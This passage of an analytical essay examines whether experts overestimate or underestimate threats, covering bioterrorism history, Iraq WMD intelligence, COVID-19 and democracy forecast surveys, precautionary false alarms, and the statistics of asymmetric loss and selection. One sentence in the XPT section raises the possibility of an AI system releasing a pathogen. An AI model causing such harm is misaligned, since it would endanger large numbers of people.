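Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, surprised almost everyone when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Outsiders learned only afterwards that it had also spent four years trying to make and spread two disease agents. Assessors had underestimated the sect's intentions. But its biological attacks had all failed, even though it had money, trained scientists and years without interference. Those failures gave sceptics their best evidence that biological weapons are hard to make.

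In the case of the 2001 anthrax letters, experts looked for the threat in the wrong place. The day after the September attacks, William Cohen, a former defence secretary, predicted that al-Qaeda would strike next with biological weapons. The letters followed within weeks, but the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Leitenberg, writing while the case was still open, explicitly excluded the sender from his conclusions about what terrorists could do. He warned that nobody could tell what the letters implied until investigators had ruled out a link with American biodefence.

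Intelligence agencies have also overestimated biological weapons programmes. US officials counted about 13 countries with offensive programmes in mid-2001, but by 2005 had cut that number by between a quarter and a third. The most damaging overestimate was of Iraq. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active, and that most parts of it were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stocks and no active programme. Analysts had remembered how much Iraq once hid from them, and took missing evidence as a sign that it was hiding weapons again. As with the GAO's review of AIDS forecasts, correcting for an underestimate had led to an overestimate.

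A count of these cases would be a poor guide to whether experts overestimate or underestimate more often. Underestimates come to light when somebody defects or attacks, so the count leaves out programmes that are still secret. Overestimates can go undetected for just as long, because a suspected country can rarely prove that it has no weapons. The overestimate of Iraq's weapons is so clear only because an army occupied the country and inspectors could look wherever they liked.

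### Skill and organisation

Many experts expected terrorists to use biological weapons, but almost no terrorists succeeded. One explanation is that assessors counted recipes and materials and left out skill and organisation. Leitenberg, who objected to this reasoning, cites a Pentagon advisory board's 1997 statement that chemical and biological agents were relatively easy to obtain. He also cites Senator Bill Frist's 2005 claim that a few technicians of middling skill could mount a major attack with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment.

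Leitenberg blamed part of the error on the word "bioterrorism". Once officials used it for the whole subject, he argued, they credited terrorists with abilities that only governments had shown. In one exercise in 2005, an al-Qaeda splinter group had a sophisticated smallpox weapon. But documents that American forces captured in Afghanistan suggested that al-Qaeda itself had not even begun laboratory work after several years of interest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which accused the WMD Commission of exaggeration, also complained that such exercises routinely ignored the organisational and technical difficulties.

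Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compared past weapons programmes and found that even well-funded ones struggled. Much of what their scientists needed was tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill and judgement that are hard to pass on in writing. This knowledge belonged to teams as much as to individuals, so secrecy, poor management and staff turnover could destroy it. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012), examined laboratory achievements that had alarmed security analysts. The scientists responsible told her how much they had relied on experience built up in their own laboratories, which their published papers did not convey.

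Leitenberg lists five separate things that a group must master. If it had an even chance of mastering each one, independently of the others, its overall chance would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An assessor who considered only whether the group could get the materials would put the chance at 50%, which is 16 times the correct figure.

By the same arithmetic, an expert recruit who raised the chance of success at every stage to 90% would raise the overall chance to 59%. Graham and Talent likewise told senators to worry more about biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology. The FBI's account of the anthrax letters fits this warning, because it attributes them to a lone specialist, who would have had the skill that Aum's members lacked.

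Others accepted that biological weapons were beyond terrorists' abilities at the time but doubted that this would last. The biosecurity analyst Gerald Epstein told Congress in 2005 that the details of the current threat mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would inevitably bring such weapons within reach of people who wanted them. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" meant a longer period than the several years Epstein had in mind for building defences. He has been right so far, but his reply was about timing and doesn't settle whether terrorists will eventually gain the ability.

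In October 2026 researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, challenged the idea that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. People can learn routine laboratory techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The researchers accept that such expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but maintain that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that these are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living organisms.

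Those numbers show that the need for basic skill is a weak barrier, but not that basic skill is enough. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes that aimed at military weapons, and Leitenberg was criticising scenarios with mass casualties, whereas Jia and colleagues are concerned with the easiest way to do harm. A novice might be able to attempt a small attack and still have no realistic chance of causing the epidemic imagined in Dark Winter.

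If basic skill is enough, hundreds of thousands of people could have carried out an attack, and attacks must have been rare mainly because hardly any of them wanted to. If an attack also takes judgement and organisation, many would-be attackers may have failed or given up. Attacks would be very rare in either case, so the historical record can't easily show which explanation is right. The difference matters for the future because better training or AI assistance could lower a skill barrier, but making attacks easier would not in itself end a shortage of people who want to cause mass death.

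## Expert surveys and reviews that cover many hazards

HIV, BSE, influenza and bioterrorism are famous cases, which makes them a poor sample of threat assessments. Some researchers have instead asked many experts the same questions about what would happen by a set date, then compared the answers with events. Others have checked long lists of past warnings. These studies also found errors in both directions. For example, British and American experts underestimated the toll of COVID-19, while political scientists overestimated threats to American democracy.

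### COVID-19 and bird flu

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the course of the pandemic to the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). They used social media to recruit experts from the professions that journalists were then asking for predictions. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists.

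| Question | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts' log error | Public's log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | −0.20 | −1.41 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | −0.09 | +0.53 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | +0.34 | +1.04 |

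The experts' median forecast of British deaths was 60% too low, but they also thought the virus was more than twice as deadly worldwide as it was. The public thought infection was much rarer and much deadlier than it was, and these errors partly cancelled out in their forecast of deaths.

These four questions partly test the same thing. Nobody could count infections directly, so Recchia and colleagues estimated them by dividing deaths by the fatality rate. The respondents also had to guess how the government and the public would behave for the rest of the year, and a wrong guess would have pushed their forecasts of infections and deaths in the same direction.

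Each expert also gave four ranges, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the correct answer. On average 1.8 of the four did, when three should have. The public's average was 0.5. The survey's design may explain part of the experts' overconfidence, because it asked for a single number first and people tend to set their ranges close to a number they have just given.

In the United States, McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 weekly surveys between February and May 2020, each with 15 to 22 specialists in modelling infectious disease. Five asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The group's central forecasts ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, below the 336,802 deaths that the paper used as the outcome. Early forecasts of cases were also too low. In the first four surveys,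 the group's median forecast for the end of the same week was on average 51% below the number reported. Over the next nine, the average error was only 2.5%. By then the experts had begun to receive feedback on their forecasts, but the epidemic was also growing more slowly, which made it easier to predict.

The modellers' ranges were much better than their central forecasts. All five of the group's ranges for deaths and all 13 of its 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the outcome. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the group gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. McAndrew and Reich had averaged the experts' probability distributions, so disagreement between experts widened the group's range even if each expert was too sure. But Recchia and colleagues note that in two weeks of March, cases were well above the top of the 80% range published at the time.

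*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that health workers and other members of the public both expected a smaller pandemic than the one that occurred. But all these surveys concern one disease in one year, so their agreement is weak evidence about epidemics in general. Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, by contrast, were too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven predictions that the review classed as best-case scenarios were still too high.

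In 2006, researchers including Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University surveyed medical and non-medical experts about H5N1 bird flu, which officials feared would start a pandemic. Fischhoff told Carnegie Mellon Today that the medical experts' estimates suggested "a bigger risk than anything else we are facing". Alarm was already widespread. According to a note added in 2008 to *Pandemic Influenza Risk Communication* (2004), many experts had thought a devastating H5N1 pandemic might be imminent, but that feeling had since faded. A different and much milder virus caused the 2009 pandemic.

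The experts of 2006 may still have been right, because a pandemic could have been the greatest danger of the time even if it was unlikely in any given year.

### Threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks experts how likely particular events are. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compared the forecasts with the outcomes for 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that kills more than ten people. Each event had 254 forecasts on average. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% of them happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average probability was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

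The experts were nevertheless good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The middle row of the table below is approximate because it comes from subtracting the other two rows from the total.

| Median probability given by the experts | Events | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The experts ranked the events well but set the probabilities too high, so Little could correct their forecasts. He first grouped individual forecasts by stated probability and checked how often the events in each group happened. Forecasts below 10% were about right, averaging 5% for events that happened 3% of the time. Events that experts rated at 40–50% happened less than a quarter of the time, and those they rated above 90% happened 61% of the time.

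He then fitted a smooth curve relating the experts' median forecast to how often such events occurred. An analyst can correct a new forecast by replacing it with the matching frequency on the curve. In November 2024, for example, the median expert gave a 70% chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals and recommend removing some of them, and the curve lowered this to 41%. A 50% forecast that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 fell to 14%. The curve left the very highest forecasts almost unchanged.

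Subtracting the same amount from every forecast would have worked much less well. The experts' forecasts were 23 percentage points too high on average, but subtracting 23 points from each would turn a 5% forecast into -18%, and would lower the median forecasts above 75%, most of which were right.

Little's measure of accuracy was the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The individual experts' forecasts scored 0.20, and the group medians scored 0.17 before correction and 0.10 after it.

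Someone who knew only that 22% of the events would happen, and gave that probability for each, would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17. The experts' uncorrected medians were therefore no more accurate than this constant forecast. The experts did know something about which events were more likely, but their overestimates cancelled out the benefit until Little corrected for them.

The improvement to 0.10 is probably somewhat overstated, because he doesn't mention testing the curve on a separate set of events. Many of the events also depended on the same few elections and the same president, so the 69 outcomes contain less information than 69 independent ones would.

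It is also unclear whether the experts' error was pessimism. People who are unsure often give answers near 50%, which are too high for any list of mostly rare events, good or bad. Bright Line Watch asked about too few neutral or welcome events to test this explanation. The experts who rated American democracy lowest also overestimated bad events the most, which is some evidence of pessimism. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate, but even their estimates were almost 20 points too high.

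### Alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often argue that governments act on dangers that turn out not to exist. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms of this kind. They confirmed four:

- the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976
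- the warning labels that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- American regulators' reluctance to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food
- a US government decision in 1971 to plant more maize in case a crop disease, southern corn leaf blight, returned and destroyed much of the harvest

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators ignored. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which experts raise false alarms, partly because of how they defined a false alarm. They counted a case only if regulators had acted against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not what regulators had suspected.

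The study counted only cases that had led to regulatory action, so it excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but no government had restricted the vaccine. Excluding the claim makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but it would be an obvious false alarm in a study of whether people overestimate threats.

Hansen and Tickner classed about a third of the 88 cases as real risks, but a real risk can still be much smaller than people feared. They classed acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The American research programme they cite found that most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered. By the same reasoning, the projections of up to 136,000 vCJD deaths would not count as a false alarm, because 178 people died. Hansen and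 Tickner were not entirely consistent, since they counted the maize disease as a false alarm even though it returned in 1971, because it did less damage than the year before.

They considered another third of the cases undecided, including the health effects of mobile phones. Safety is hard to prove, and the cancer agency they cite had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The number of false alarms would stay at four if every undecided case proved dangerous and rise to more than 30 if every one proved harmless.

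The list of cases is also a poor sample. Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and most of their cases came from a few books and articles, several by authors who thought regulators overreacted. The list therefore shows that many accusations of overreaction were wrong or unproven, but not how often regulators were wrong. It also can't show that false alarms are rarer than missed dangers, because the editors of the European series chose the missed dangers separately as case studies.

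### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists, who have also been accused of alarmism, tend instead to err "on the side of least drama". They meant that scientists demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one.

Much of their evidence comes from earlier studies that compared measurements with the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic sea ice also melted faster in summer than the models had projected. Temperatures rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range.

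Experts also overestimated some threats. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a large hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. The 1992 forecast still counts as an overestimate, although a hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica appeared in the Arctic in 2011.

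Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the studies they drew on covered only a small share of all climate projections. They had picked projections that were prominent in public debate, and two of the main comparisons used much of the same data. Several of their examples therefore repeat a single finding, that projections of sea-level rise were too low. The error was also modest. Sea level rose about 1.65 times as fast as the projected 2 mm a year, a log error of −0.22, whereas some projections of vCJD were off by factors of hundreds.

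The argument made by Brysse and colleagues is harder to test for the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a rise in sea level of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The projection left out changes in how fast the ice sheets would flow into the sea, because the models couldn't reproduce the changes already under way. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Brysse and colleagues saw the omission as a choice of the least alarming option, though they accepted that it was too early to know whether the range was too low.

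RealClimate (2019), a blog about climate science, argued that examples such as the ice sheets show scientists' preference for things they can quantify over things they can only describe, rather than an aversion to drama. Scientists who avoid drama should underestimate consistently, but those who leave out whatever they can't quantify will overestimate if the missing process would have reduced the harm. American AIDS forecasters overestimated in this way when they overlooked the fall in new infections among gay men.

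Interviews support the idea of least drama more directly. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, a contributor to two IPCC reports, also thought the reports had underemphasized extreme possibilities. These are two people's recollections, but they describe scientists toning down what they believed, which a preference for numbers would not explain.

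### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast dangers to humanity and to try to persuade one another. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in forecasting contests. Williams reports the participants' views on disease in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*. The table gives their median probabilities for the period up to 2100, from a survey at the end of the tournament.

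| Event | Biological risk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.85% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogen does so | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogen reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogen does so | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about natural catastrophes, but the experts thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as likely. At least one group must be badly wrong, and it is not yet clear which. The expert figures are also less reliable because only 14 participants specialised in biological risk. Eight of them were graduate students, and seven of the 14 answered the final survey. The organisers recruited partly among people who study threats to human survival, who are likely to think such threats unusually serious. Williams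 warns that the experts don't represent the field.

Both groups put the risk from natural disease below the historical rate. Several teams calculated from past epidemics that a pathogen had about a 20–24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. For a pathogen that was not genetically engineered, the experts' median estimate was 8% and the superforecasters' was under 4%. Most forecasters went below the historical rate because of advances such as vaccines and antibiotics, so whether their estimates were too low depends on how much those advances will help.

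The experts' forecasts about biological weapons are hard to reconcile with their fear of extinction. They expected 3.4 attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 2. But the experts' median forecast for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, and the superforecasters gave small positive numbers. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their answers, or that the experts were thinking of other ways a disaster could happen, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

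By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across the Olympiad and three other AI tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

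The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. These forecasts were 60 and 32 times the actual amount, which was 0.01 million tonnes. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Such results, like the years without a major bioterrorist attack, are weak evidence for judging between a cautious forecaster and an alarmed one.

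The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so these results can't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth about engineered pathogens.

### Direction by field

| Field | Direction of error | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | Too low | One pandemic |
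| Ebola deaths, 2014 | Too high | One epidemic |
| Threats to American democracy | Too high | Linked events, nearly all unwelcome |
| Sea level | Mostly too low | Few projections, overlapping data |
| AI progress | Too low | Four tests |
| Climate technology | Too high | Two technologies |
| Engineered pandemics | Unknown | No outcomes yet |

No single correction would suit all these fields. Doubling every estimate would have improved the British forecast of COVID-19 deaths but made the forecasts of Ebola and American politics worse. Even among epidemics, the direction of the error differed from one disease to the next.

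Whether experts overestimate or underestimate a threat seems to depend at least as much on the kind of question as on the field. Experts often underestimated things that were already growing quickly, such as COVID-19 cases in March 2020 and the abilities of AI systems. They more often overestimated the chance that a feared event would happen at all, as with the threats to democracy and, less clearly, the attacks in the terrorism surveys. Ebola is an exception, because forecasters overestimated it when it was already spreading fast. HIV in the United States is another. There are so few independent cases that this pattern is only a hypothesis.

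AI misuse combines a fast-growing ability with a rare event. If the pattern is real, the same experts could underestimate what AI systems will soon be able to do and overestimate how often people will use them to cause mass harm.

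## Why institutions and methods push estimates up or down

Whether experts overestimate or underestimate a threat may depend on the kind of question, but it also depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Officials have a reason to announce a high number if they fear blame for missing an epidemic, and a low one if they fear harming the beef trade. Statistical methods can also push an estimate up or down, even when nobody involved has anything to gain.

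### When an underestimate costs more

Suppose an agency has to announce a single figure, x, for a death toll. Each death by which the figure is too low costs u, and each death by which it is too high costs o. If u and o differ, the agency faces asymmetric loss. Let F(x) be the probability that the toll will be x or less. Raising the figure by one saves u if the toll turns out higher, which has probability 1 − F(x), and costs o if it doesn't, which has probability F(x). The agency should keep raising the figure until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

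u × (1 − F(x)) = o × F(x), so F(x) = u ÷ (u + o)

The best figure to announce is therefore the u/(u + o) quantile, which is the value that has a u/(u + o) chance of the toll being at or below it. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the same result in general form.

If understating costs nine times as much as overstating, the agency should announce the 90% quantile. Take an invented hazard whose toll is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 1,000 deaths and the standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is 1.5, so about two-thirds of possible tolls lie between 220 and 4,500. The 90% quantile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median:

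1,000 × e^(1.28 × 1.5) ≈ 6,800

The table shows how the best figure changes with the costs and with the agency's uncertainty. The median is 1,000 throughout.

| Cost of understating : overstating | Quantile | Figure if log standard deviation is 1.5 | Figure if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 150 | 530 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 6,800 | 1,900 |
| 99 : 1 | 99% | 32,800 | 3,200 |

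An agency that announces a toll of 6,800 is acting rationally, even though it sees a 90% chance that the toll will be lower. The figure misleads only people who take it for a central estimate. The mistake is easy to make because forecasters asked only for their best prediction may report a quantile like this without saying so, as Gneiting notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009).

The gap between the announced figure and the median is widest for the least understood hazards. As new data reduce the uncertainty, the announced figure falls from 6,800 to 1,900 even if the agency's median stays the same.

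Caution can also compound. If a minister mistakes the adviser's 6,800 for a median and applies the same margin again, the government will plan for about 47,000 deaths. The chance of a toll that high is 0.5%, although the adviser and the minister each meant to allow for a one-in-ten risk.

American regulators habitually use cautious estimates of risk, according to Nichols and Zeckhauser in *The Perils of Prudence*. If one set of assumptions implied one cancer per 100,000 people and another implied ten, they wrote, most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate. Suppose the higher figure has a 10% chance of being right and the lower a 90% chance. The expected risk is then 1.9 cancers per 100,000, and the agency's figure is about five times that.

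If asymmetric loss explains a high estimate, the people who announce it should privately expect a lower figure. This happened in the 2009 influenza pandemic. One of the scientists behind the White House scenario said he would bet on fewer deaths, and Britain's modellers produced accurate forecasts that ministers never used in public. Asymmetric loss does not explain the American AIDS projections of 1986. The forecasters expected those numbers to prove too low, but they proved too high because the forecasters had missed a fall in infections.

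British intelligence on Iraq comes closer to deception, though it may not have been deliberate. An earlier review by Lord Butler, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016), saw signs that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had estimated Iraq's capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" that was "not always declared as such". Ministers reading those estimates could not have known how far to adjust for that caution.

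### Selection and the fall towards the mean

Some estimates get attention because they are high. Each of these reflects both the hazard and some error, and the highest tend to have errors that, by chance, make them too high.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, set out the mathematics. Suppose that the true sizes of a class of hazards follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and that estimates of them contain random errors with variance s². Given an estimate b, the best guess at the truth is

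m + (b − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so only half of the excess over the mean remains. For threats, the natural scale is powers of ten. Suppose the typical hazard of some kind kills 100 people, and both the true tolls and the errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten. An assessor estimates that a new hazard of this kind will kill 10,000 people, which is two powers of ten above the typical toll. Halving that excess gives a best guess of 1,000. If the errors had three times the variance of the true tolls, only a quarter of the excess would remain and the best guess would be about 320.

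The same formula raises low estimates. If the assessor had expected a single death, the best guess would be ten. Selection therefore causes overestimates only when people pick out the high estimates, as governments do when they rank hazards and act on the worst. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, but the highest estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. If three hazards were equally deadly and the errors had a standard deviation of one power of ten, the one that looked worst would seem about seven times as deadly as it was. With ten hazards, the figure would be about 35 times.

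Medical journals apply a similar filter. van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million published results and found strikingly few that were too weak to be statistically significant. In a sample of 732 results selected to avoid this filter, weak results were the most common. They also proved that the filter exaggerates effects most in studies with little statistical power, which are usually small.

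Correcting for selection is easy if the distribution of true values is known. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant results. The uncorrected estimates were too high on average, but a correction that used the right mean and variance removed the bias. Nobody knows the right mean for engineered pandemics or AI misuse. An analyst who uses the mean for ordinary crimes will shrink a prediction of mass deaths to almost nothing, while one who uses the mean for past pandemics will barely change it. The correction also assumes that true values follow a bell curve. If extreme hazards are more common than a bell curve implies, analysts should shrink high estimates less.

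Selection fits the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the fear of H5N1 bird flu thirty years later. Both viruses had infected few people and drew attention because of what experts thought they might do. Selection fits AIDS and BSE less well, because doctors and vets noticed those diseases in actual patients and cattle. But it helps explain how the public heard about them, because journalists could choose among many forecasts and the largest, such as the forecast of 136,000 deaths from vCJD, made the best story.

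### Judging forecasters after disasters

People tend to examine a forecaster's record after something terrible has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated how this affects forecasters' rankings. One simulated forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another, the "extremist", always added a large constant to the first one's forecast. Across all 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But among the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35).

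A forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a catastrophe has a reason to exaggerate. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, nobody checks the forecast if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and the forecaster looks wise if it does. Some researchers still evaluate forecasts this way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) lists recent comparisons of weather models that scored forecasts only when an extreme event occurred, so false alarms weren't penalized.

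The penalties for a missed warning can be severe. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

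False alarms also bring blame, as they did for NASA after its Arctic ozone warning of 1992 and for WHO after the influenza pandemic, but nobody went to prison for them. A missed disaster has identifiable victims, whereas the cost of a false alarm falls on taxpayers and on other programmes that go without money. Fear of blame will therefore probably push estimates up more often than down. This effect should be strongest just after a conspicuous failure, when assessors know that someone will check their work.

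### Threat inflation and Iraq

Political scientists call it threat inflation when officials present a danger as greater than the evidence warrants. Security agencies have an obvious motive to do this, because their budgets depend on having threats to defend against. But a large budget is poor evidence of inflation, since a real threat would also increase spending. Iraq is a more informative case, because investigators could compare what analysts knew, what they wrote and what leaders told the public.

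The WMD Commission, a presidential panel, examined the American record in 2005. (A different commission later forecast a terrorist attack by 2013.) The panel's *Case Study* of Iraq starts with an underestimate. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 war they learned that its programme was far more advanced than anyone had thought. After that surprise, they gradually came to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

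For example, most agencies thought that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, although they had the same dimensions and material as tubes that Iraq used in conventional rockets and had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called the explanation a cover story. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

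The panel found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts all denied that any had affected their judgements. Their denials are limited evidence, because few analysts would admit to bending their conclusions. After considering earlier inquiries that had also blamed the analysts, the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, argued that it was crucial to examine the roles of the White House and Downing Street.

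Two facts in the British record count against a purely political explanation. The assessments Butler criticised were made between 1995 and 1998, years before ministers had to win support for an invasion. He also found the committee's work on chemical and biological weapons too suspicious but was impressed by its work on nuclear weapons, where it had considered alternative explanations and openly corrected its earlier mistakes. Chemical and biological programmes are harder to rule out because they can use equipment that also has civilian uses, so analysts serving the same government were more inclined to assume the worst about them.

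Leaders then made the estimates sound firmer. Butler concluded that the British government's September 2002 public dossier may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed (PBS, 2004). In a 2016 discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Joshua Rovner argued that once a government had used intelligence to win a public debate, it could no longer add nuance or reconsider. Robert Jervis replied to such criticism that people would have judged the exaggerations very differently if the war had gone well or if troops had found weapons.

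### Pressures to play a threat down

The British agriculture ministry, which both promoted and regulated farming, is the clearest case of an institution with a reason to minimise a danger. Its officials seem to have been sincere about BSE. But even when nobody lies, a conflict of interest can determine which questions seem urgent to officials and whether new evidence, such as a cat dying of a similar disease, leads them to reconsider an old conclusion.

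Scientists also have professional reasons for restraint. Brysse and colleagues trace scientists' preference for "least drama" to the value they place on dispassion. One of their examples is permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Some of that carbon will escape as the ground thaws, but at the time of their review no IPCC projection had included this effect. They also suspect that climate scientists toned down their findings because opponents attacked anyone who sounded alarmed.

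Critics of climate scientists allege that they exaggerate to win funding and attention. The climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote that media coverage pushes scientists to "offer up scary scenarios" and leave out their doubts, and that each of them has to find a balance between being effective and being honest. Critics often quote his remark about scary scenarios but leave out his hope that scientists would be both. If Brysse and colleagues are right, scientists feel pressure to be dramatic mainly in interviews, and pressure to be restrained mainly in journal articles and official assessments. An outsider who compares one scientist's press quotes with another's published papers could then mistake the effect of the setting for a disagreement.

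Scientific caution can also protect a high estimate when most experts believe it. Newby and Thomas, who predicted a small vCJD epidemic, say that Nature welcomed their first paper but did not publish it. The journal that eventually did consulted six referees because it wanted some with no ties to the government's advisory committee. When Newby and Thomas later criticised rival forecasters for reaching the same view late, the forecasters replied that "To be right too early is to be wrong". Newby and Thomas are not neutral, and referees can object to a paper because it is weak. But a norm against departing from the consensus would push estimates towards that consensus, whether it is high or low.

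### What assessors can measure

Poor surveillance usually makes a threat look smaller than it is, because many cases go uncounted. AIDS spread unnoticed through much of Africa for this reason. When a disease has already attracted attention, poor surveillance can also make it look more dangerous than it is, as happened in 2009, when doctors missed most mild cases of influenza.

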